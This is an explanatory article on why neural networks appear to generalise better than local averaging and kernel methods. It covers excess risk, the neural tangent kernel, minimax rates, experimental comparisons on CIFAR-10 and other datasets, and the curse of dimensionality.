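# Why neural networks generalise better than local averaging and kernel methods, and why no theory of it is agreed

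## What are these three kinds of method, and what does it mean to generalise better?

In supervised learning, a program receives examples of inputs paired with outputs, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them or molecules with their boiling points, and produces a rule for predicting the outputs of new inputs. A rule generalises well if its predictions are accurate on those new inputs. Accuracy on the training examples does not show that a rule generalises, because a lookup table can reproduce them perfectly but cannot predict the output for any other input.

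Local averaging predicts by averaging the outputs of nearby examples. Kernel methods add up fixed similarity functions, one centred on each example. Neural networks pass the input through layers of simple adjustable units. Networks now outperform the two older methods on many tasks, and researchers do not agree on why. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory is emerging, but acknowledges that there is "no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" networks do so well.

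### Risk, and where error comes from

The standard set-up has n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input x is a list of d numbers and each label y is a single number. All the pairs come independently from one unknown probability distribution, which also produces the future cases. A loss function scores one prediction. Under the squared loss, predicting f(x) when the label is y costs (y − f(x))². The risk of f is its average loss on new cases,

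R(f) = E[(y − f(x))²],

and its empirical risk is the same average over the training examples.

Noise in the labels puts a floor under the risk. For squared loss the best possible predictor, or Bayes predictor, is f∗(x) = E[y | x], the mean label among all cases that share the input x. Subtracting its risk from that of f leaves the excess risk, which works out as a squared distance:

R(f) − R(f∗) = E[(f(x) − f∗(x))²].

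When comparing methods, one generalises better than another if it reaches a lower excess risk from the same number of examples. This differs from having a smaller generalisation gap, which is risk minus empirical risk. *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2022) points out that the gap typically shrinks like 1/√n, while the excess risk can shrink faster. A small gap also does not imply a good predictor, since a rule that always answers 7 has almost no gap but may be badly wrong.

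Many methods search a class F of candidate functions for one with low empirical risk. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the expected excess risk of such a method into three parts:

- Approximation error is the excess risk of the best function in F. It remains even with unlimited data.
- Estimation error is the extra risk from minimising the empirical risk in place of the true one.
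- Optimisation error is the extra risk from an algorithm that does not find the exact minimiser.

Enlarging F lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more examples reduce. Networks differ most from the older methods in their optimisation error. Kernel ridge regression has an exact solution, so its optimisation error is almost zero. A network's empirical risk is a non-convex function of its weights, and Bach (2026), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, warns that the optimisation error may never go to zero. According to Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, analyses built around a function class often assume exact minimisation, and therefore no optimisation error, while analyses built around training follow one specified algorithm. They add that combining the two requires compatible estimates.

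### The three estimators on one small dataset

Take two input variables and three training examples: (0, 0) with label 0, (0, 1) with label 0, and (1, 0) with label 1. The label equals the first variable, and the second is irrelevant. The task is to predict the label of (1, 1), which is 1.

A local averaging method predicts

f̂(x) = w₁(x) y₁ + … + wₙ(x) yₙ,

with weights that are non-negative, add up to one, and are largest for training inputs close to x. The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives weight 1/k to each of the k closest examples. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator makes wᵢ(x) proportional to a similarity such as exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how far "nearby" reaches. There is no search through a class of functions, so Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, splits the error differently, into a bias (the neighbours' true values differ from the value at x)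 and a variance (an average over few labels keeps much of their noise).

The two nearest neighbours of (1, 1) are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two-neighbour rule answers ½. Now relabel the data so that the second variable matters and the first does not. The weights stay exactly as they were, because they depend on the inputs alone, and the answer is again ½. (A decision tree also averages labels within cells, but it uses the labels to choose the cells, so this description does not cover it.)

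Kernel ridge regression (KRR) starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity function that satisfies a condition called positive definiteness. Every such kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions H with its own norm ‖f‖. For many common kernels the norm is large when f is rough. KRR picks the function in H that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

where λ sets the price of a large norm. The minimiser must be a weighted sum of the functions k(x, xᵢ), since any component of f orthogonal to all of them leaves the training predictions unchanged and only adds to the norm. That reduces the problem to n unknown coefficients, with the solution

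f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. *Theoretical Analysis of KRR* (Wu, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to penalised linear regression on a fixed, possibly infinite list of features of x. The kernel determines the features, so the data determine only their coefficients.

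With the Gaussian similarity above, h = 1 and λ close to zero, the formula gives the three labels weights of about −0.37, 0.61 and 0.61, so the prediction at (1, 1) is 0.61. KRR weights can be negative and need not add up to one, but they too depend only on the inputs, and relabelling the data leaves the prediction unchanged, as before. A kernel that ignored the second variable would have given a prediction of 1, but someone would have had to choose it in advance, and it would fail on the relabelled data. In practice people set k, h or λ by checking predictions on held-out examples, so the labels do influence the weights, but only through that one number.

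A network with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

f(x) = η₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + η_m σ(w_m·x + b_m).

A common choice for the activation function σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(u) = max(u, 0), which makes each neuron's output positive on one side of a boundary and zero on the other. Training adjusts the output weights ηⱼ and also the wⱼ and bⱼ, which determine where the boundaries lie. Adjusting the wⱼ and bⱼ makes feature learning possible. If they stayed at random starting values, the model would be linear regression on m fixed features, and so a kernel method.

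A single neuron with w = (1, 0), b = 0 and η = 1 fits all three examples in the small dataset and predicts 1 at (1, 1). On the relabelled data, w = (0, 1) does the same, so the labels can align the feature with whichever variable matters. But they do not guarantee this, because w = (1, −1) also fits the three original examples exactly and predicts 0 at (1, 1). A penalty on the size of the weights would favour (1, 0), the shorter vector. In larger networks, many solutions fit the data, and the one found depends on the training algorithm, not just the formula for the network.

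### When a network is a kernel method in disguise

Training starts from random weights θ₀, where θ stands for all the network's parameters together. Near that point a first-order expansion approximates the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

with the gradient taken in the parameters. The right-hand side still depends on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in θ. It is a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), and these never change. The kernel that belongs to such features is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

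K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) works out the expansion neuron by neuron. The output weights contribute the features σ(wⱼ·x), and the inner weights contribute ηⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x, with all weights at their initial values. For a ReLU, the slope σ′ is 1 on the active side of the neuron's boundary and 0 on the other. The linearised model can therefore adjust its output on each side of a boundary, but the boundaries stay at their random initial positions. Gradient descent in small steps takes this model to the fit closest to θ₀. This is equivalent to fitting the initial network's residuals by KRR with the NTK, in the limit of a vanishing penalty.

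The expansion is accurate at the start of any training run. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when the expansion stays accurate, so that the network and its linearisation follow nearly the same path until training stops. Training is rich when the network departs from the linearisation because its features have changed. Simon and colleagues note that definitions of feature learning vary, but all require at least that the hidden neurons' responses to a given input change during training.

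Which of the two occurs depends largely on the scale of the network's output. Suppose the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel and the difference between the network's predictions and those of its linearisation both shrink like 1/α.

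Width matters through the same mechanism. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), which introduced the kernel, proves that the kernel stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network matches kernel regression with the NTK. Both results depend on how the network's output scales with its width. For a hidden layer of m neurons, multiplying the sum of their contributions by 1/√m leads to lazy training as m grows, whereas multiplying it by 1/m leads to a limit in which the features keep changing.

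An experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows both regimes in one architecture. They generated labels from a network with three neurons and trained a two-layer ReLU network on them. The trained network's neurons turned towards the directions of the original three when the initial weights were small and barely moved when they were large, but the training loss was near zero in both cases. With 100 input variables, the test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

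A lazy network therefore has every limit that applies to all kernel methods. It may still outperform a badly chosen kernel, but only rich training can give it an advantage over all kernels.

### Rates, and what a comparison requires

Theorists usually judge a method on a class of possible targets f∗. A method's worst-case risk is its largest expected excess risk over the class. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (Hayakawa and Suzuki, 2019) defines the minimax risk as the smallest worst-case risk that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate as the speed at which the minimax risk falls as n grows.

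A method's rate determines its sample complexity, the number of examples it needs to reach a given excess risk. If the risk falls like n^(−r), reaching a level ε takes about ε^(−1/r) examples, leaving constants aside. For ε = 0.01, that means 100 examples when r = 1 and 10,000 when r = ½. If we know only that the target's slope never exceeds some limit, the minimax rate has r = 2/(d + 2), where d is the number of input variables. With ten variables, reaching the same ε takes about 10¹² examples, an instance of the curse of dimensionality. Bach shows that plain local averaging attains this rate, so no network can improve on the exponent for that class. Networks can have a provable advantage only on a narrower class of targets with some further structure. A method is called adaptive if it learns faster when such structure is present, even though the structure isn't specified in advance.

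To prove that method A beats method B on a class of targets, we need an upper bound on A's error that holds for every target in the class, and a proof that B's error stays above that bound for at least one of them. Comparing upper bounds for both methods isn't enough, because B may do much better than its bound. For example, Wu derives two upper bounds for KRR. A coarse argument gives a rate of 1/√n, and a finer one gives a rate that approaches 1/n for kernels whose features fall off quickly in importance. A network with an upper bound of n^(−3/4) could look better than KRR when compared with the coarse bound and worse when compared with the finer one, even though the KRR estimator is the same.

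A lower bound for one kernel is not enough either, because another kernel might do better. The usual solution is to bound all linear estimators, which are methods that predict a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. These include nearest neighbours, Nadaraya-Watson and KRR with any kernel chosen beforehand. Hayakawa and Suzuki point out that if the labels come from a mixture of two targets, a linear estimator returns, noise aside, the same mixture of its answers for each target, so its error on the mixture cannot exceed the larger of its two separate errors. A linear method that did well on a class would therefore do equally well on all mixtures of its members. Often these mixtures form a much larger class with a slower minimax rate, and linear methods can then do no better than the slower rate. For a class of piecewise constant functions, that rate is 1/√n,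 while deep networks come within logarithmic factors of 1/n. The bound for deep networks assumes ideal optimisation, so it applies to the best-fitting network in the class, which gradient descent might not find.

Akiyama and Suzuki also account for training. Their targets are ReLU networks with one hidden layer and at most d neurons. Mixing two of these can double the number of neurons, and every linear estimator has a worst-case risk of at least about n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), where (d+2)/(2d+2) falls from ⅔ at d = 2 towards ½ as d grows. On the same targets, a network trained first by gradient descent with added noise, and then by ordinary gradient descent, has a risk of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. However, the trained network must have exactly as many neurons as the target, and the guarantee holds only above a sample size that grows exponentially with d. The theorem therefore shows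 that the trained network does better for very large samples, but not whether it does better for ordinary ones.

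## How large is the gap in practice, and where does it vanish?

Most direct comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers train each method on 50,000 of the photographs and test it on the other 10,000. To use least squares, they fit ten numbers to each image, one per class, and predict the class with the largest number. The results below are accuracies on the test images, where random guessing scores 10%. Nearly all date from 2019 to 2023, when computing exact kernels for a dataset of this size first became practical.

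### From nearest neighbours to the best fixed kernel

Nearest neighbours do badly on raw pixels. Copying the label of the closest training image gives about 39% accuracy, according to the notes for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n. Two photographs of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel if the dog has moved, while photographs of a dog and a ship may be close if their backgrounds are similar. Regression with a Gaussian kernel has the same weakness but does better. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 60%.

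Kernels improve much when their similarity function copies the design of a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Many also use global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions before the output. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* gave the first exact calculation of the NTK for these designs on all of CIFAR-10. With eleven layers and pooling, the kernel scored 77.4% and a trained network of the same design scored 82.9%. Neither used extra training images, weight decay or batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's responses during training), so the 5.5-point difference is a fairly clean measure of the gap.

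In the same experiments, the gap also depended heavily on the design. Without pooling, a three-layer kernel beat the corresponding network by 64.5% to 60.0%, although that network did not fully fit its training data. Extra depth helped the trained networks but barely changed the kernels' results, and at 21 layers the network reached 75.6% while the kernel was still at 64.1%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, then raised the kernel's accuracy without training a network. They proved that adding global pooling to the kernel gives the same predictions as keeping the unpooled kernel and adding every shifted copy of every training image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other. Large shifts produce unnatural pictures, so they devised a local form of pooling that corresponds to small shifts only. They tested it on the NTK and on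 the kernel of an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains, known as the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The best NNGP scores were:

- 66.8% without pooling
- 78.5% with global pooling
- 80.8% with local pooling
- 82.2% with local pooling and a mirror image of each training picture
- 88.9% after a further step, which filtered the images with 2,048 small patches cut at random from the training set.

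The last step adapts the features to the images without using the labels, so the method is still a linear estimator in the sense of the previous section. Its accuracy is about the same as that of AlexNet, the network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012.

*Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares a kernel with a much stronger network. The network uses only small filters, local averaging and ReLUs, and the kernel is built from the matching operations. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 96% accuracy and the kernel 90%. The two are less closely matched than they look, because the network trained on more varied altered copies of the images, while the kernel had only mirror images. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) adds that no finite network corresponds exactly to this kernel, and that the kernel was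 tuned on the test images, which probably raised its score.

Adlam and colleagues removed part of the mismatch by training a kernel of this type on twenty versions of each training image, a million in all. It scored 91.2%, which they believed to be the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method. The network scored 96.0%, so the kernel still made more than twice as many errors. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the kernel scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%, so the kernel made about twice as many errors there.

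By 2022 the best convolutional networks were above 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to a table in Misiakiewicz (2022), *When do neural networks outperform kernel methods?* Networks this accurate have usually been pretrained on much larger image collections, so their lead over a kernel trained on CIFAR-10 alone reflects more data as well as a different method.

### Which causes can the experiments separate?

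Lee and colleagues carried out the most systematic comparison. They tested a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks with and without global pooling. For each, they began with a baseline of a small learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), squared loss and no regularisation, then added one change at a time. They also trained a linearised version of each network, which has the same finite width but cannot change its features.

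The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies, rounded to the nearest per cent. The networks use the standard weight scaling from NTK theory. "Tuned" means a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping were all available. Whitening is a preprocessing step that evens out the variation across directions in pixel space.

| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
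|---|---|---|---|
| One network, plain training | 46 | 61 | 81 |
| One network, tuned | 55 | 77 | 82 |
| Average of 64 networks, plain training | 58 | 71 | 85 |
| Average of 64 linearised networks | 58 | 65 | failed to converge |
| NTK | 58 | 67 | 77 |
| NTK, whitened images | 60 | 70 | 83 |
| One network, tuned, augmented images | 69 | 86 | 87 |
| Best kernel, whitened and augmented images | 62 | 73 | 85 |

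A single network's predictions depend partly on its random starting weights, which adds error. The kernel formula for an infinitely wide network gives the average prediction directly, so it avoids this error. Averaging the predictions of 64 fully connected networks raises accuracy from 46% to 58%, level with their kernel. Most of that kernel's advantage over a single plain network therefore comes from lower variance, and is little evidence of which features are better.

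**Learned features.** The study's cleanest test of feature learning compares averaged ordinary networks with averaged linearised ones. Both have the same architecture, finite width and training images, and averaging removes most of the randomness from both, but only the ordinary networks can change their features. This ability made no measurable difference for the fully connected design and added about six points for the convolutional design without pooling. For the pooled design, the linearised networks trained too slowly to give a usable comparison. The nearest substitute is the infinite-width kernel, which is eight points behind the averaged networks on ordinary images. Whitening the images for the kernel removes most of that difference, but whitening also helps networks, so part of the gap could return if both used it.

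**Training methods.** Tuning adds 16 points to the single unpooled convolutional network. These gains can't simply be set apart from feature learning, because two of the three methods, a large learning rate and weight decay, also take a network away from its kernel. Above a critical learning rate, training no longer follows the linearised path. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in KRR with the NTK in effect pulls them towards their starting values. Lee and colleagues found that the two methods together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Their experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from better features and how much from ordinary regularisation.

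**Data augmentation.** Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. It takes little extra computation for a network, which can process new copies as it trains, but a lot for a kernel, because the similarity table grows with the square of the number of images. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation by fitting many kernel predictors to separately augmented datasets and averaging them. On the unpooled design, the kernel then reached 73%, more than 12 points behind the network. Adlam and colleagues later fitted one kernel to all the augmented images together and reached 81.3%, about four points behind. They used a wider range of alterations, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the earlier gap came from limits on computation. The fully connected kernel gained much less, rising from 62.4% to 64.1%, against 69.4%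 for its network.

**Architecture.** Kernel accuracy on ordinary images ranges from 58% to 77% depending on the architecture, without any feature learning. This difference is larger than any gap in the table between a kernel and a plainly trained network of the same architecture. Architecture and feature learning also interact. Reusing the same filters at every position should help a convolutional network recognise an object that has moved, but without pooling, this reuse has no effect on the predictions in the limit of infinite width. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting the test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay kept much more of its accuracy. The network benefits from filter reuse only when training takes it far from its kernel, so the contributions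 of architecture and feature learning cannot be separated into fixed amounts.

The size of the gap also depends on the kernel. Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP kernel usually predicts better than the NTK, even though the NNGP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. Comparing a network only with its NTK can therefore overstate the advantage of networks over kernel methods in general.

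### Does the gap grow with more data?

Learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples n, can show whether one method's saving in data over another is a constant factor or grows, which a single accuracy cannot. Suppose each method's error follows a power law, proportional to n^(−r), like the rates in the previous section. If two methods have the same exponent r, the ratio of the sample sizes they need to reach the same error is constant, so one might always need three times as many examples as the other. If the exponents differ, that ratio grows as the target error falls.

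Adlam and colleagues measured such curves for kernels on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. After a slow start on the first hundred or so examples, each kernel's squared error fell roughly as a power law over four to five orders of magnitude in training set size. The exponent was lowest for the fully connected kernel, higher for the unpooled convolutional kernel and highest for the pooled one. Power-law improvement therefore does not require feature learning, and a better fixed kernel can improve the exponent as well as the starting point.

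Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that networks still had a better exponent than their own NTKs in several realistic image tasks. This matters more for theory than a few points of accuracy, because a constant-factor advantage could come from many small improvements in training, while a better exponent means that the kernel falls further behind as the data grows.

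The same logic suggests that the gap should vanish on small samples, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes does. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that a convolutional network and its NTK had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples. But in small-data experiments by Shankar and colleagues, well-tuned networks beat both the NTK and the group's own stronger kernels. The sample size at which a network overtakes a kernel depends on the network, how carefully it was trained and which kernel it is compared with.

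### Where kernels match or win

The best-known case where kernels beat neural networks is image classification with fully connected networks, a design that few people would choose for photographs. Under squared loss and without augmentation, the kernel reaches 58% accuracy, higher than any single network that Lee and colleagues trained, including the tuned ones. When they replaced squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best single network rose to 59.0%, roughly level with the kernels. With augmentation, the network wins clearly.

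The case for kernels is stronger on small tables of measurements. The usual test is a group of 90 datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), in which each example is a short list of attributes. Misiakiewicz cites results that put the NTK near the state of the art there. Shankar and colleagues found that simple Gaussian kernels, properly tuned, did slightly better overall. An all-purpose measure of similarity is therefore enough to make kernels competitive on these data, without deriving one from a network. This is probably because a short list of chosen attributes leaves less for a method to discover than thousands of raw pixels do.

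Adlam and colleagues also tried kernels on two scientific problems with far more data. One was to predict how well altered versions of a virus's shell protein would work, which matters in designing gene therapies. The benchmark has six ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, with 82,000 to 284,000 examples. Their convolutional kernel beat the best previously reported result on three divisions and fell short on the other three. The largest gain was a rank correlation of 0.64 against 0.48, and the largest shortfall was 0.34 against 0.39. They had tuned the kernel on only 2,000 examples, because each new setting required a new similarity table.

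The other problem was to predict the biological activity of small molecules from about 350,000 examples. The kernel's average precision was 0.265. Two standard graph networks, which pass information along the bonds of a molecule, scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best network at the time scored 0.301. The kernel thus beat both standard networks but lost to the best one, so the gap depends on whether we compare similar designs or the best results of each approach.

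Even on images, networks do not always clearly outperform kernels when the training set is large. A pooled kernel trained on 1.6 million synthetic images from CIFAR-5m scored 89.1% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, and ResNet-18, a standard network, scored 89.0% after training on CIFAR-5m. The two designs differ, and both may have reached the highest accuracy on real images that training on these synthetic ones allows. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels, the kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation. Published figures for two networks, also without augmentation, were 43.1% and 45.4%. All three scores are low, and augmentation would probably help the networks more, since they can use it with little extra computation.

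### The limits of the tests

These comparisons have stayed small because exact kernels need so much computation and memory. The largest kernel that Adlam and colleagues computed, for five million images, takes up about 100 terabytes. The computation for each entry in a pooled kernel also grows with the square of the number of pixels, so an entry takes 2,401 times as much computation for standard images of 224 by 224 pixels as for CIFAR-10 images. This is why they stopped at Tiny ImageNet, although the full ImageNet collection, with 1.2 million photographs, contains fewer images than their largest dataset.

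None of these experiments includes language modelling, where networks have had some of their greatest success. Kernels that match the attention layers of language models exist, so the difficulty is scale. Language models learn from trillions of words, and a table of similarities between a trillion training positions would have 10²⁴ entries, about 40 billion times as many as in the kernel for five million images.

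Approximate kernels avoid the full table, but they are a poor substitute for the missing test. Adlam and colleagues compared four approximations with the exact method on 1.6 million images, and all four were clearly less accurate, even at the largest size the researchers could run. If an approximate kernel did badly at the scale of a language model, the experiment would not show whether the approximation or the fixed features caused this.

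## Why does local averaging need so many examples in high dimension?

Nearest neighbours did so badly on CIFAR-10 partly because distances between raw pixels are misleading. A more general reason is that local averaging needs several examples close to each new input, and in a space with many dimensions most examples are far away.

### How the error depends on dimension

Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube [0, 1]^d evenly and the label noise has variance σ². Suppose also that the target is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two inputs never differ by more than some constant B times the distance between them. To predict at x, average the labels of the examples within a distance of about h. Because the weights add up to one, the error splits into two sums:

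f̂(x) − f∗(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(yᵢ − f∗(xᵢ)) + Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(f∗(xᵢ) − f∗(x)).

The first sum is label noise, which is zero on average. A neighbourhood of width h covers a share of about h^d of the cube and so contains about nh^d examples. Averaging that many labels leaves a variance of about σ²/(nh^d). The second sum is the bias. Every neighbour lies within about h of x, so the bias is at most about Bh. The excess risk is therefore at most of order

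B²h² + σ²/(nh^d).

A smaller h reduces the squared bias but increases the variance, because there are fewer labels to average. The two terms have the same order when h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−2/(d+2)). Bach obtains the same exponent for averages over a fixed grid of cells, for Nadaraya-Watson and for nearest neighbours. For nearest neighbours, k should grow like n^(2/(d+2)).

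Ignoring constants, an excess risk of 0.01 requires neighbourhoods of width h = 0.1 to keep the bias low enough, and the cube contains 10^d of them. Keeping the variance low enough takes 100 examples in each neighbourhood, or 10^(d+2) in total. That is 10,000 examples for two variables and 10¹² for ten, the figure given in the first section. Halving the excess risk to 0.005 takes 4 times as many examples with two variables and 64 times as many with ten.

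With fewer examples, the neighbourhoods have to be larger. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, point out that if data are spread evenly over a unit cube in d dimensions, a cube holding a share p of them must have sides of length p^(1/d). A cube holding 1% of the data has sides of 0.1 for two variables and 0.63 for ten. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the sides would be 0.9985, so the neighbourhood would span almost the full range of every pixel value.

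### The lower bound, and what smoothness changes

No method can improve on this exponent for Lipschitz targets in general. We can show this by dividing the cube into cells of width h and building a target with one small bump in each cell, of height about Bh, pointing up or down at random. Labels from other cells carry no information about a given bump, so any method has to infer the bump's direction from the roughly nh^d noisy labels in its cell. If σ²/(nh^d) is as large as B²h², the noise hides the bump and the method can do little better than guess. A wrong guess gives a squared error of about B²h² in that cell. The smallest h at which a method can still detect the bumps is the one that balanced bias and variance above, so the lower bound is again of order n^(−2/(d+2)).

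The rate improves if the target is smoother. Stone's *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* derived the best possible exponent for targets with s bounded derivatives, and his *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) extended the result to error averaged over the inputs. For squared error, the minimax rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The table shows how many examples this rate implies for an excess risk of 0.01, again ignoring constants.

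| Input variables | One derivative | Two derivatives | Five derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 250 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² | 10⁵² | 10²² |

The missing constants can also grow quickly with d and s, so these are not realistic sample sizes. But they show that smoothness can offset dimension only if the number of derivatives grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

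Ordinary local averaging cannot take advantage of more than two derivatives. In one dimension, the difference between a neighbour's value and the value at x expands as

f∗(xᵢ) − f∗(x) = f∗′(x)(xᵢ − x) + ½f∗″(x)(xᵢ − x)² + …

The first term is positive on one side of x and negative on the other, so most of it cancels in the average if the neighbours surround x evenly. This reduces the bias from order h to order h², and the excess risk to order n^(−4/(d+4)), which is the minimax rate for two derivatives. The second term has the same sign for every neighbour, so non-negative weights cannot cancel it. For example, if f∗(x) = x² and we predict at 0, every neighbour has a value above zero, so their average does too, even though this target has derivatives of all orders. With ten variables and a target with five derivatives, a local average therefore still needs about 10⁷ examples, although 10⁴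 could be enough.

Bach describes one remedy, which is to fit a linear function to the neighbours instead of averaging them. Higher-degree polynomials can exploit further derivatives, but a polynomial of degree four in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients, so every neighbourhood must contain at least that many examples. KRR can use extra smoothness more easily, partly because its weights can be negative.

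### Does every variation of the target need its own examples?

The rates above describe the worst target in a class. Bengio and colleagues claim that for an individual target, the number of examples a local method needs depends on how often the target changes, because the method needs examples for each change. The upper bound above is consistent with this. If we keep B in the calculation, the number of examples is proportional to B^d, so with ten variables, a target that can vary twice as fast takes about a thousand times as many.

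Their proofs concern predictors that add up Gaussian similarities of one fixed width, with at most one Gaussian centred on each training example. These include KRR and support vector machines, a related kernel method for classification. The sign of the sum gives the predicted class. Along any straight line, a sum of k such Gaussians plus a constant can change sign at most 2k times. In their example, a line crosses a wavy boundary between two classes 19 times, so reproducing it takes at least ten Gaussians, and therefore at least ten examples.

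Bengio and colleagues' second case is parity. The input is a string of d zeros and ones, and the label is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Changing any single digit reverses the label, so a string's nearest neighbours always have the opposite label. They prove that classifying all 2^d strings correctly with Gaussians centred on such strings requires at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians with non-zero weight, which is 524,288 for strings of 20 digits.

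They also trained a support vector machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings with 15 digits. It was wrong on 90% of the test strings, far worse than guessing, because most of them differed by one digit from a training string and the machine gave them that string's label. In all their parity experiments, the error on new strings was at least 50%.

Yet these targets can have short descriptions. The formula for a sine wave stays the same length however many times the wave crosses zero. Parity takes one line of code, and a checkerboard with many separate regions follows a simple rule. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* argues that a learner that preferred short programs could learn such functions from few examples, despite their many variations.

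Neural networks can express parity compactly too. The label depends only on the sum of the digits, and a zigzag function of that sum gives the right answer. A ReLU network can compute this function with d + 1 neurons for d digits, or 21 for 20 digits. The weights of all but one neuron point in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). This shows only that a small network for parity exists, not that gradient descent would find it.

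The argument of Bengio and colleagues has several gaps, most of which they point out themselves:

- The theorems count the Gaussians needed to reproduce a boundary exactly. If few examples lie near the wavy boundary, a straight line may be accurate enough, and two Gaussians can produce one.
- The result for parity depends on where the Gaussians sit. If they can sit anywhere, d + 1 of them along the diagonal of the cube are enough.
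- The extension to local methods in general is a conjecture, with a supporting argument but no full proof.

The second gap matters most for the comparison with networks, because it shows that the obstacle is the rule tying each Gaussian to a training example, not the Gaussian shape. The argument also doesn't cover all kernels. A kernel that compared two strings only by their number of ones would need roughly one example for each possible count, but someone would have to know in advance that only the count mattered.

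### What if the data have few dimensions?

The derivation above assumes that the inputs fill the whole cube, but real data may not. Photographs of one object in different light and from different angles vary in only a few ways, even though each contains thousands of pixel values. If the inputs lie on a curved surface with d₀ dimensions, a neighbourhood of width h contains about nh^(d₀) examples instead of nh^d. Replacing d with d₀ in the derivation gives an excess risk of order n^(−2/(d₀+2)). For d₀ = 4, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about a million examples, however many pixels there are.

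Kpotufe (2011) proved in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* that nearest neighbours achieve this automatically. He defines dimension by how quickly the share of the data inside a ball falls as the ball shrinks. Halving the radius halves the share on a curve and quarters it on a surface. The definition applies separately around each input, so one region of the data can have a lower dimension than another. It also covers data that do not form a single surface, such as long lists of numbers that each have only a few non-zero entries.

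The best k depends on this unknown dimension, but Kpotufe shows how to choose k at each x without estimating it. As k grows, the variance falls like 1/k, while the distance to the k-th neighbour, which bounds the bias, rises. Kpotufe picks the k at which 1/k, times a rough allowance for noise, about equals the square of that distance. This choice nearly achieves the best rate for the dimension around x. It uses no labels, so the method is still a linear estimator.

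Low-dimensional data can therefore explain why nearest neighbours work at all on inputs with thousands of variables, but not, by themselves, why networks do better. Kpotufe also proves a matching lower bound. If the data have the same dimension d₀ everywhere and the target is only known to be Lipschitz, no method has a worst-case rate better than n^(−2/(d₀+2)). Under these assumptions, a network may gain a constant factor but cannot improve the exponent of the worst-case rate.

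Networks can also adapt to low-dimensional data, according to results reviewed in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (Banerjee and Sarkar, 2026). Some of these results require the network's size and form to be chosen to suit the dimension, whereas the distance to the nearest neighbours adjusts automatically. The theory of this adaptation is therefore stronger for nearest neighbours than for networks.

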